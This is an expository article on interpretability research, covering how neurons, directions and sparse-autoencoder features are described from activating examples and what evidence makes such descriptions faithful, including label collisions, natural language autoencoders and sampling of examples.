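# What a faithful explanation of a learned neural feature should show

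## Features, activations and the usual way of explaining them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers each layer uses in its calculations, but no engineer decides what the intermediate results should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. They usually study features, which are quantities inside the trained network that take a value, called an activation, on every input. If a feature has high activations on pictures of dogs' faces and low activations on everything else, it seems to detect dogs' faces, and a researcher can give it the short description "dog face".

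Other people then build on the description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, lists uses for a well-understood feature that include monitoring a network for the feature's activation and changing the feature's value to alter the network's behaviour. Both uses depend on the description being correct. If a feature described as detecting fraud actually responds to the word "invoice", a fraud monitor built on it would raise alarms over ordinary bookkeeping.

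*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Researchers have mostly chosen neurons, directions or the outputs of sparse autoencoders as the parts.

### Neurons, plain and gated

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector x, a long list of numbers that carries the results of its computation so far. The neurons that researchers usually study are in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which take x as input and add their output to it. In the older design, a neuron has one list of input weights. It multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, a step known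 as ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second vector, its output weights, by the activation, and the layer adds the product to x.

A neuron can therefore be treated as a function that takes in text and outputs one number at each token. The last step of the calculation is simple, but x depends on every earlier layer, so the input weights alone seldom show which words or phrases will raise the number. This is why explanations rely on examples.

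Many current language models, among them Llama, use a more complicated neuron with a gate. In the common version, SwiGLU, the neuron has two lists of input weights and multiplies two sums together:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad g = \langle w_{\text{gate}}, x\rangle, \quad u = \langle w_{\text{in}}, x\rangle, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, the multiply-and-add operation described above. Swish is a smoothed ReLU. For large positive z it nearly equals z, and for negative z it dips slightly below zero, never lower than about −0.28. Because u can be positive or negative, the activation can be too, and each sign can arise in two ways.

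*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting such neurons and examines one in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output weights point towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" a likelier next token. Both of its input lists point in the opposite direction. The table lists the four sign combinations. For each, it gives an illustrative activation for sums of size 2 and 3 and the pattern that Gerstner and Schütze found in the strongest examples.

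| Gate sum g | Other sum u | Activation if the sizes are 2 and 3 | Strongest examples for the "again" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | +5.3 | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | −5.3 | next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| negative | positive | −0.7 | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | +0.7 | "again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |

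From the weights alone, they had expected the two sums to agree in sign and the activation to be positive most of the time. Instead, 67.7% of activations had a positive gate and a negative second sum. The readable cases, where both sums are negative, made up about 17% and never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12. Lists of the largest positive and largest negative activations would both have missed these cases. This single neuron was picked for a demonstration and doesn't show how many others behave like it. But for any gated neuron, "the strongest examples" may mean up to four different lists, one for each combination of signs.

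### Directions, and why a neuron may have several meanings

A layer with n neurons produces n activations at each token. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space, where each neuron is one axis. A property need not line up with an axis, so a researcher can choose any direction, written as a vector d of length one, and take the dot product of d with the activations. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4 and d is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The dot product has a value on every input, so it is a feature in the same sense as a neuron.

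The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store properties along directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some properties have a direction, from a strong version, in which all do. They cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

Researchers became interested in directions because neurons can be polysemantic. A feature is polysemantic if it responds to several properties that seem unrelated. For example, the small language model that Bricken and colleagues trained has a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. Three properties can share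 two neurons, for instance, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one property is present, the readings along the other two directions are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. This works as long as the properties rarely occur together.

People often confuse polysemanticity, which can be observed in a single feature, with superposition, which is a hypothesis about how a whole layer stores properties. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because the layer has too few neurons for each property to have its own. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. If a two-neuron layer stores two properties along its two diagonals, both neurons are polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as properties.

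Bricken and colleagues give another case, a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four properties, A to D. Exactly one property is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron activates only on A, the model predicts the right token for A but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron activates on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings. Researchers dispute how common such polysemantic neurons are in large models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which researchers introduced to replace them.

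### Sparse autoencoders

If the useful directions are unknown in advance, something has to find them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector x and computes a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each number by a direction of its own and adds up the results, together with a constant vector, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small:

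$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every non-zero fᵢ, so the SAE learns to represent each x with few dictionary entries, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this objective, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the method as a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty. Each fᵢ is one SAE feature. Some researchers call it a "latent" because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, "feature" now has several meanings.

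Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part, so anyone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

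An SAE is trained only on the model's activations, not on what the model does with them, so in principle a feature could reflect a regularity in the text that plays no part in the model's output. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by removing the Arabic feature's contribution while the model ran, which worsened the predictions of tokens in Arabic script. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations is also imperfect, and descriptions of its features cannot cover what it leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

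### Collecting, describing and testing

Neurons, directions and SAE features are explained in much the same way. Suppose an SAE for a language model has a feature, number 4117, that nobody knows anything about yet.

A researcher begins by running a large body of text through the model and recording the feature's activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline that follows this pattern, using 10 million tokens split into passages of 256. Feature 4117's activation is zero on almost all of those tokens. The text has to be broad enough to activate the feature. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never activated on those 10 million tokens. The share fell to 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data.

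Next the researcher sorts the passages by activation, keeps the strongest, trims them to a few words on either side, and marks the tokens on which the feature was active. For feature 4117 the top of the list might look like this, with the activation in brackets:

- Fold in two «cups» of flour (9.1)
- then add a «pinch» of salt and (8.7)
- one «tablespoon» of olive oil, warmed (8.6)
- about a «teaspoon» of vanilla (8.4)

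A person or another language model looks for what the marked tokens have in common and writes a description, such as "units of measurement in recipes". Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, for this. They gave it 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed after the text. They drew the examples from a wider range of activations than just the strongest, which affects what the description covers. At their settings, describing a million features costs about 200 US dollars.

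The last step is to test the description on text that wasn't used to write it. A second reader, who has the description but no access to the feature, predicts where feature 4117 will activate. Given "stir in a cup of sugar", the reader predicts activity on "cup", and the recorded activation is 8.0. Given "she put down her cup and left", the reader predicts no activity, and the record shows zero. Given "add 50 millilitres of solvent to the flask", the reader again predicts no activity because the text isn't a recipe, but the feature activated at 4.2 on "millilitres". The description "units of measurement in instructions" would have predicted this activation, but the four top examples fit both descriptions. Researchers use several methods to summarize the agreement between prediction and record as a score.

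In this form, the procedure goes through the steps once, but some newer systems repeat them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an AI agent propose competing descriptions and write prompts to distinguish between them. They report better explanations than a single pass gives. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activating cases by meaning before describing them, then revises each description against the neuron's actual activations.

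### From image networks to Neuronpedia

Researchers were interpreting neurons by looking at the examples that activate them well before language models became the main object of study. Sharkey and colleagues list attempts from 2009 onwards to interpret individual neurons and filters in deep networks, many of them image networks. They connect these attempts with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, the view that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system.

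Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work for text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read the excerpts on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 activated most strongly, wrote a description, and then predicted the neuron's activations from that description. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, or that it has one GPT-4 did not find. OpenAI allowed for both possibilities and added that human writers still did better than GPT-4.

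SAE features came into wide use soon afterwards, and researchers applied almost the same procedure to them. The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, a website that began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code. Users can now search over 50 million features and other vectors, including by the meaning of their descriptions. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

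A feature's page on Neuronpedia typically gives a description, the top-activating examples and the output tokens that the feature most promotes. Visitors can also try the feature on their own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* justifies this option by noting that the strongest examples can mislead. Some descriptions come without a test score. For example, GPT-4o mini described feature 26291 in an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M as "terms related to qualifiers and classifications", and the feature's page shows "No Scores" for that description.

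## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

"Terms related to qualifiers and classifications" is a believable description of feature 26291, but nobody can tell from reading it whether it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reaches its output. They give the example of a system with an extra component that learns from human-written reasons to write a reason for each decision. These reasons would sound human regardless of how the model reached its decisions.

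Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Suppose a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights never show what the model relied on. The worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

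Part of the problem is easier for features, because the recorded activations show whether a description predicts correctly, regardless of how plausible it sounds. For feature 4117, "units of measurement in recipes" was plausible, but the activation on "millilitres" showed that it was too narrow.

Measures of faithfulness that leave out human opinion can still score a random explanation above a correct one. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, studied methods that explain an image classifier through a handful of visual concepts, each weighted by its importance to a class. To check the existing measures, they built one explanation from the classifier's own final-layer weights, so that it was correct by construction, and another from random concepts and weights. By one measure, the random explanation reproduced the classifier's top choice 97.6%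 of the time and the correct one only 9%. That measure trained a small network to get from the concepts to the answer, so the network could learn the link between them that the explanation was supposed to supply. Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods with a simpler measure that only adds up the weighted concepts. In object recognition, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, matched the classifier's top choice 99.2% of the time but misplaced about a fifth of the probability across the classes.

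Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. For example, the description "plural nouns" might predict a feature's activations well in news articles and badly in computer code. Reporting both results would be more useful than rejecting the description because it fails on code.

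### What "detects plural nouns" can mean

A researcher who labels a feature "detects plural nouns" may be making several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't show whether the others are true.

The weakest interpretation of the label "plural nouns" is that the feature activates when a plural noun is present. This is also true of a feature that activates on every noun, so it doesn't show that the feature activates only on plural nouns. Similarly, a feature labelled "abstract reasoning" may activate throughout a worked proof because it responds to a stock phrase that people use when they reason. A researcher can test this by inserting the phrase into text that contains no reasoning.

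Even when a feature activates on plural nouns and nothing else, that description may not distinguish it from its neighbours, because a feature in the next layer may do exactly the same. And if only one feature in the model fits the description, later layers may still not use it, so removing it would not change the output.

Even a feature with the expected effect may play no part in the model's normal computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a small example based on work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. A model's internal state consists of three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. In the plural-noun example, A would be a sentence with a plural subject, B a sentence with a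 singular one, and an output of 1 would mean a plural verb.

A researcher suspects that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the number of the subject. Its value is √2 on A and 0 on B, which fits. The researcher then gives B the value that v has on A, by adding √2 × v to B's state:

$$(0,0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1,0) = (1,1,0), \qquad \text{output} = 1 + 0 = 1$$

The model produces a plural verb, as the researcher predicted. But in the unaltered model, the difference between the two outputs comes entirely from the third number, which the edit didn't change. The direction v detects the plural from the first number, which has no effect on the output. The edit changes the output through the second number, which was zero for both sentences before the edit. So v tracks plural subjects and has the expected effect, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. Lamsiyah and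 colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't suggest that all SAE features behave this way. They also note that removing a feature the model does use may change nothing if the model has another way to reach the same answer.

To support the claim that a model uses a feature in a particular computation, researchers must trace the steps before and after it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for subject–verb agreement in the language model Pythia-1B. Some neurons activate strongly on plural subjects, while their activations on singular subjects are about the same as on words that aren't nouns. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, some neurons promote the correct verb form and others seem to oppose it. *Sparse Feature Circuits*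 (2024), by Marks and colleagues, gives a similar account using SAE features, where fewer than 100 components explain most of the model's performance on agreement. In both cases, "detects plural nouns" describes one step in a computation whose later steps are also known, at least for the sentences tested.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues classify evidence about SAE features as weak, moderate or stronger. The table shows how these levels depend on what a researcher is claiming. A hard negative is an input that resembles the activating examples but doesn't activate the feature.

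| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | A selection of activating examples | Correct predictions on new text, for inputs that activate the feature and inputs that don't | Success on hard negatives and counterexamples, and a description that separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Success on other kinds of data, well-calibrated predictions, equal supervision for rival methods, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
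| The feature has a role in a mechanism | Joint activation with other features, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | An intervention with the predicted effect | Inputs that vary only the relevant meaning, controls for SAE reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the model |
| The feature can control behaviour on a task | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally careful selection for rival methods, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

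The levels apply to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper. The description of feature 26291 has weak support because it comes with examples but no score. A good result from a second reader on new text would raise the support to moderate. It wouldn't support any claim about the feature's role in a mechanism, since each row needs its own evidence.

Moderate evidence can also support a false claim. In the three-number model, the researcher's edit had exactly the predicted effect, which counts as moderate evidence that v has a role in the mechanism. Only a test of the other routes would have exposed the mistake. The same direction could still be a good way to make the model produce plural verbs. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can remain useful for control when the account of its mechanism is wrong.

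### One label for many features

A description is strongly supported only if it separates the feature from similar ones, and short labels often don't. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined human-written labels for 722 SAE features in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 distinct labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features from 18 different places in the two models, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. McCann calls this sharing of labels descriptive collision, the reverse of polysemanticity.

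McCann measures the problem in bits, the unit of information that halves a set of equally likely candidates. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits. Someone who learns that the label is "plural nouns" still has 101 candidates, and needs another log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, to find the right one. For a label that covers a single feature, the remainder is zero. The average over all the features, where n is the number of features with label a, is:

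$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a}{722}\,\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader needs. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to about seven remaining candidates, since 2 to the power of 2.85 is 7.2. The label "plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits (101/722 × 6.66), or about a third.

Seven is an average on a logarithmic scale, and few features are in groups of about that size. Although 129 features have a unique label, the large groups contain so many features that a randomly chosen feature is, on average, in a group of more than 20.

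These figures probably overstate the problem for SAE features in general. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which looked for features involved in subject–verb agreement, so many of them concern grammatical number. McCann says the Gemma features share labels more often largely because more of them come from the same conceptual area. But the method also misses some collisions, because it counts two labels as different whenever their wording differs. For example, it counts "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural nouns" separately, though many readers would treat them as the same. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more often than these, but hasn't measured them.

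The labelers knew that their labels left things out, and they recorded details in notes that a collection of labels alone would lose. Their notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and several languages, and one reads "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position. not sure if spurious". Other notes say that a feature predicts "are" or "were", which describes its effect on the output rather than what activates it. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

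The usual detection tests don't reveal collisions, because they compare a description with one feature's activations at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares the feature with its nearest neighbours. For a feature f, the procedure begins by finding the k features that most often activate on the same text. For each neighbour g, it collects texts t⁺ that activate f but not g, and texts t⁻ that activate g but not f. A language model then acts as judge. Given only the description of f, it estimates for each text the probability J that f activates:

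$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^{+}) > J(t^{-})\,\big]$$

Suppose f activates on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in other contexts. One pair of texts might be "solve both equations" for f and "the dogs barked" for g. Given the description "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text, so it will be right about half the time and score near 0.5. Given "plural nouns in algebra", it should choose correctly almost every time and score close to 1. McCann suggests using eight neighbours and four pairs for each, or 32 comparisons per feature.

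McCann hasn't applied this score to real features, so nobody yet knows how existing descriptions would score. The result would depend on the choice of neighbours. The score also needs texts that activate one feature and not the other. If two features in different layers activate on exactly the same text, no description of what activates them can distinguish them.

McCann's simpler alternative is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009 even if the description predicted the activations almost perfectly. Anyone could also avoid the penalty by adding a different meaningless number to each label.

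A more basic objection is that a short label may be meant to classify a feature, not to identify it. Every SAE feature's layer and index number already identify it exactly. A library can put the same subject heading on a hundred books without misdescribing any of them, and a researcher who searches for features related to plural nouns presumably wants to find all 101. McCann allows that some collisions may be harmless, such as when a model represents the same property in several layers.

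This objection holds for labels that people use to search or sort, but not when a researcher writes that a model "uses the plural noun feature" to choose a verb, because the statement could refer to any of 101 features. It also fails when someone who wants to change the model's behaviour picks a feature that turns out to activate mainly in algebra. A shared label is faithful if it is true of every feature that has it, but it misleads readers who take it for a complete description.

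### Identifying without explaining

Conversely, a text can contain enough information to identify a model's internal state and still describe that state wrongly. This is a concern with natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). These autoencoders explain the whole activation vector at one token, whereas a feature description covers one quantity across many inputs. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives the vector and writes a few short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed vector as close as possible to the original.

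According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a public introduction to the method, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the vector. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or connected to what the vector represents. They keep it readable by first training both copies of the model on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

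*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a text picks out the right vector, not whether it describes the vector truthfully. Its example is an explanation that a state activates on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing that part with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention on the state could distinguish these versions, because they predict different changes in the model's behaviour.

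A high reconstruction score cannot guarantee that people understand the text correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "singular" and "plural" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person who read the text would be wrong about number every time.

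In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a publicly released natural language autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstructions were good, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made a noticeable difference to them. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related method detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score seemed to depend on the general subject of the text. It held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words.

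In artificial data where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on, like the swapped words in Denamganaï's argument. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer mostly couldn't use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their Claude systems by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

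Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have other evidence for their explanations. When they deleted individual claims, losing a true one harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the results were noisy and covered only claims about the input text. They also edited an explanation of Claude's state partway through a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting the related words. They converted both versions to vectors and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words picked out a state that affects the output, but point out that the evidence for this came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise treating the explanations as sources of hypotheses and paying more attention to recurring themes than to single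 claims.

Denamganaï's experiments measured what a reader can learn from these texts. Readers, some of them language models, had to choose the true account of a conversation from a set of candidates. Scores were scaled so that 0% means no better than with mismatched evidence and 100% means a perfect ranking. When the other accounts came from different conversations, readers scored 58 to 74% with the Qwen explanations. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for a second model, Gemma-3-12B. The same reader scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

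A further experiment tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which couldn't be determined from the conversation alone. Denamganaï put the hint in a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. The activation vector contained information about whether the hint had caused the answer, since a simple linear classifier could recover it, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

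## Choosing the examples: strongest, weaker and random activations

Every description of a feature is based on a sample of its activations. A researcher may want that sample to represent only the inputs that activate the feature most, or every input that activates it at all. A description that is accurate for the strongest activations can be wrong about most of the inputs that activate the feature.

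If feature 4117, whose strongest examples were units of measurement in recipes, is active on 1% of a corpus of 10 million tokens, it has 100,000 activations. The top 20 are 0.02% of them. The description may also fit the other 99,980, but the top 20 can't show that it does.

The table shows the average number of examples from each strength band that a researcher would see in a sample of 40 under different sampling rules. The distribution of strengths is invented, with many more weak activations than strong ones.

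| Activation | Tokens in the band | Top 40 | Evenly across bands | At random among active tokens | In proportion to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 40 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 6 to 8 | 900 | 0 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 4,000 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 15,000 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 11.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 80,000 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 21.0 |

### What each sampling rule shows

The simplest rule is to take the strongest examples, often called the top k. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes this as the existing approach for image features. These examples tend to share a clear pattern, but in the table they all come from the highest band, which holds 0.1% of the activations, so they would be the same even if the feature's other activations were about something else.

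Ranking images by activation takes an extra step, because a feature has an activation at every position in an image and the researcher must combine these into one score. Suppose one image has an activation of 9 at one of its 49 positions and 0 elsewhere, while another has an activation of 1 at every position. The first ranks higher by maximum (9 against 1) and the second by average (1 against 0.18), so the list of strongest images can depend on how the researcher combines the activations.

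Sampling evenly across levels of activation shows whether the pattern changes as the feature activates more weakly. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and had a human judge score examples from each. They did this because their earlier work had concentrated on the strongest examples, where many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning. But an even sample doesn't show how common each level is. In the table, the top band contains 100 tokens and the bottom band 80,000, yet each is represented by eight examples.

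A random sample of the active tokens represents typical activations. It will usually contain nothing from the top band, so it can miss a rare but strong response. Taking equal numbers from each decile (each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength) gives the same mixture on average, with less variation between samples.

A researcher can also sample tokens with probability proportional to their activation. The sample then shows where the feature's total activation comes from, which may better reflect its overall influence on the model. Bricken and colleagues plotted their Arabic-script feature with this weighting. Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5, and most of the total activation came from Arabic text. The feature therefore looks more specific in a weighted sample than in a random one,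 although both are accurate.

A researcher also needs inputs that leave the feature inactive, to see where the pattern stops, and none of these samples contains any. Random inactive inputs are easy to collect, but they are usually so different from the active ones that almost any description will exclude them. Paulo and colleagues point out that random inputs can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word will rarely appear in them. Hard negatives can show this. For feature 4117, these include uses of "cup" outside a recipe.

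Some recent pipelines combine these ways of choosing examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes each feature's description from up to ten of its strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. A second model tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 active examples and 50 random inactive ones. A harder test uses inactive examples on which a similar feature is active.

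Paulo and colleagues compared top, random and decile sampling on more than 500 SAE features. They tested every description on the same mixture of 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. Descriptions based on the top examples scored lower on average. They were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially in the lower deciles. Random and decile sampling gave very similar results, as the table would suggest. The test was designed to favor descriptions that cover the whole activation range, and Paulo and colleagues note that testing only on the strongest passages wouldn't have revealed the difference.

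The top examples can miss part of what activates a feature. For one feature, the language model saw only these examples and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw a broader sample, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A second model then used each description to predict which passages activated the feature, and was right 74% of the time with the narrow description and 93% with the broad one.

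For another feature, the broad sample did worse. The description written from the top examples was about food and leftovers, and its accuracy was 89%. The description written from the broad sample was a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, and its accuracy was 54%, when guessing would give about 50%. Since the test covered every decile, the food description must have fitted many of the weaker activations too. The pattern was probably present in the broad sample, but the model that wrote the description did not identify it.

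### Percentiles, fractions of the maximum and signs

"Weak" and "strong" can refer to an activation's rank or to its size. In the earlier example, feature 4117 had an activation of 4.2 on "millilitres", and the highest on its list was 9.1. By size, 4.2 is middling, at 46% of the maximum. But only 5,000 activations in the table are above 4, so by rank it is in the top 5%. The top decile would range from below 4 up to the maximum, and most of its activations would be less than half the maximum.

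Bricken and colleagues define their 11 intervals as fractions of the maximum activation. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, as Gerstner and Schütze describe it, instead groups a neuron's examples by rank, in ranges such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. Percentiles show how common a kind of response is, while fractions of the maximum show how the response changes as it gets stronger. A label such as "medium activation" is unclear unless the researcher says whether it refers to a percentile or a fraction of the maximum.

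Fractions of the maximum depend on a single observation, which may be an outlier. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that a feature described as "monetary values and financial information" has an activation of 156 on the marker at the start of a text. Raising the feature often still changed the model's output in line with its description, so the feature doesn't seem to be about the marker. If 4117 had the same spike on this marker, "millilitres" would drop from 46% of the maximum to under 3%, while its percentile would barely change. With 11 equal intervals, every ordinary activation would fall in the lowest. The marker could also fill the entire top-k list, since it begins every passage. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on this marker for Gemma after learning that the SAEs hadn't been trained on it.

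Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, studied 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they used images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation as positive examples and images that produced at most 20% as negative ones. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. A program then searched about two million categories for a label that separated the two groups, and chose "cross walk".

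This search left out images between the cut-offs, which makes the separation look cleaner than it is. The label "casserole" for neuron 46 correctly sorted 99.9% of the images in the two groups. But when Dalal and colleagues collected new images by searching the web for "casserole", only 45% of them reached the 80% level. For "cross walk", 165 of 186 new images (89%) reached it.

Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own images reached the 80% level, regardless of how the neuron responded to other images. For neuron 43, the label "central reservation" (the strip that divides a road) passed with 96%. But 85% of the images for other labels also reached the 80% level, so the label explains little about what activates the neuron. The team considered these other images in a separate statistical test.

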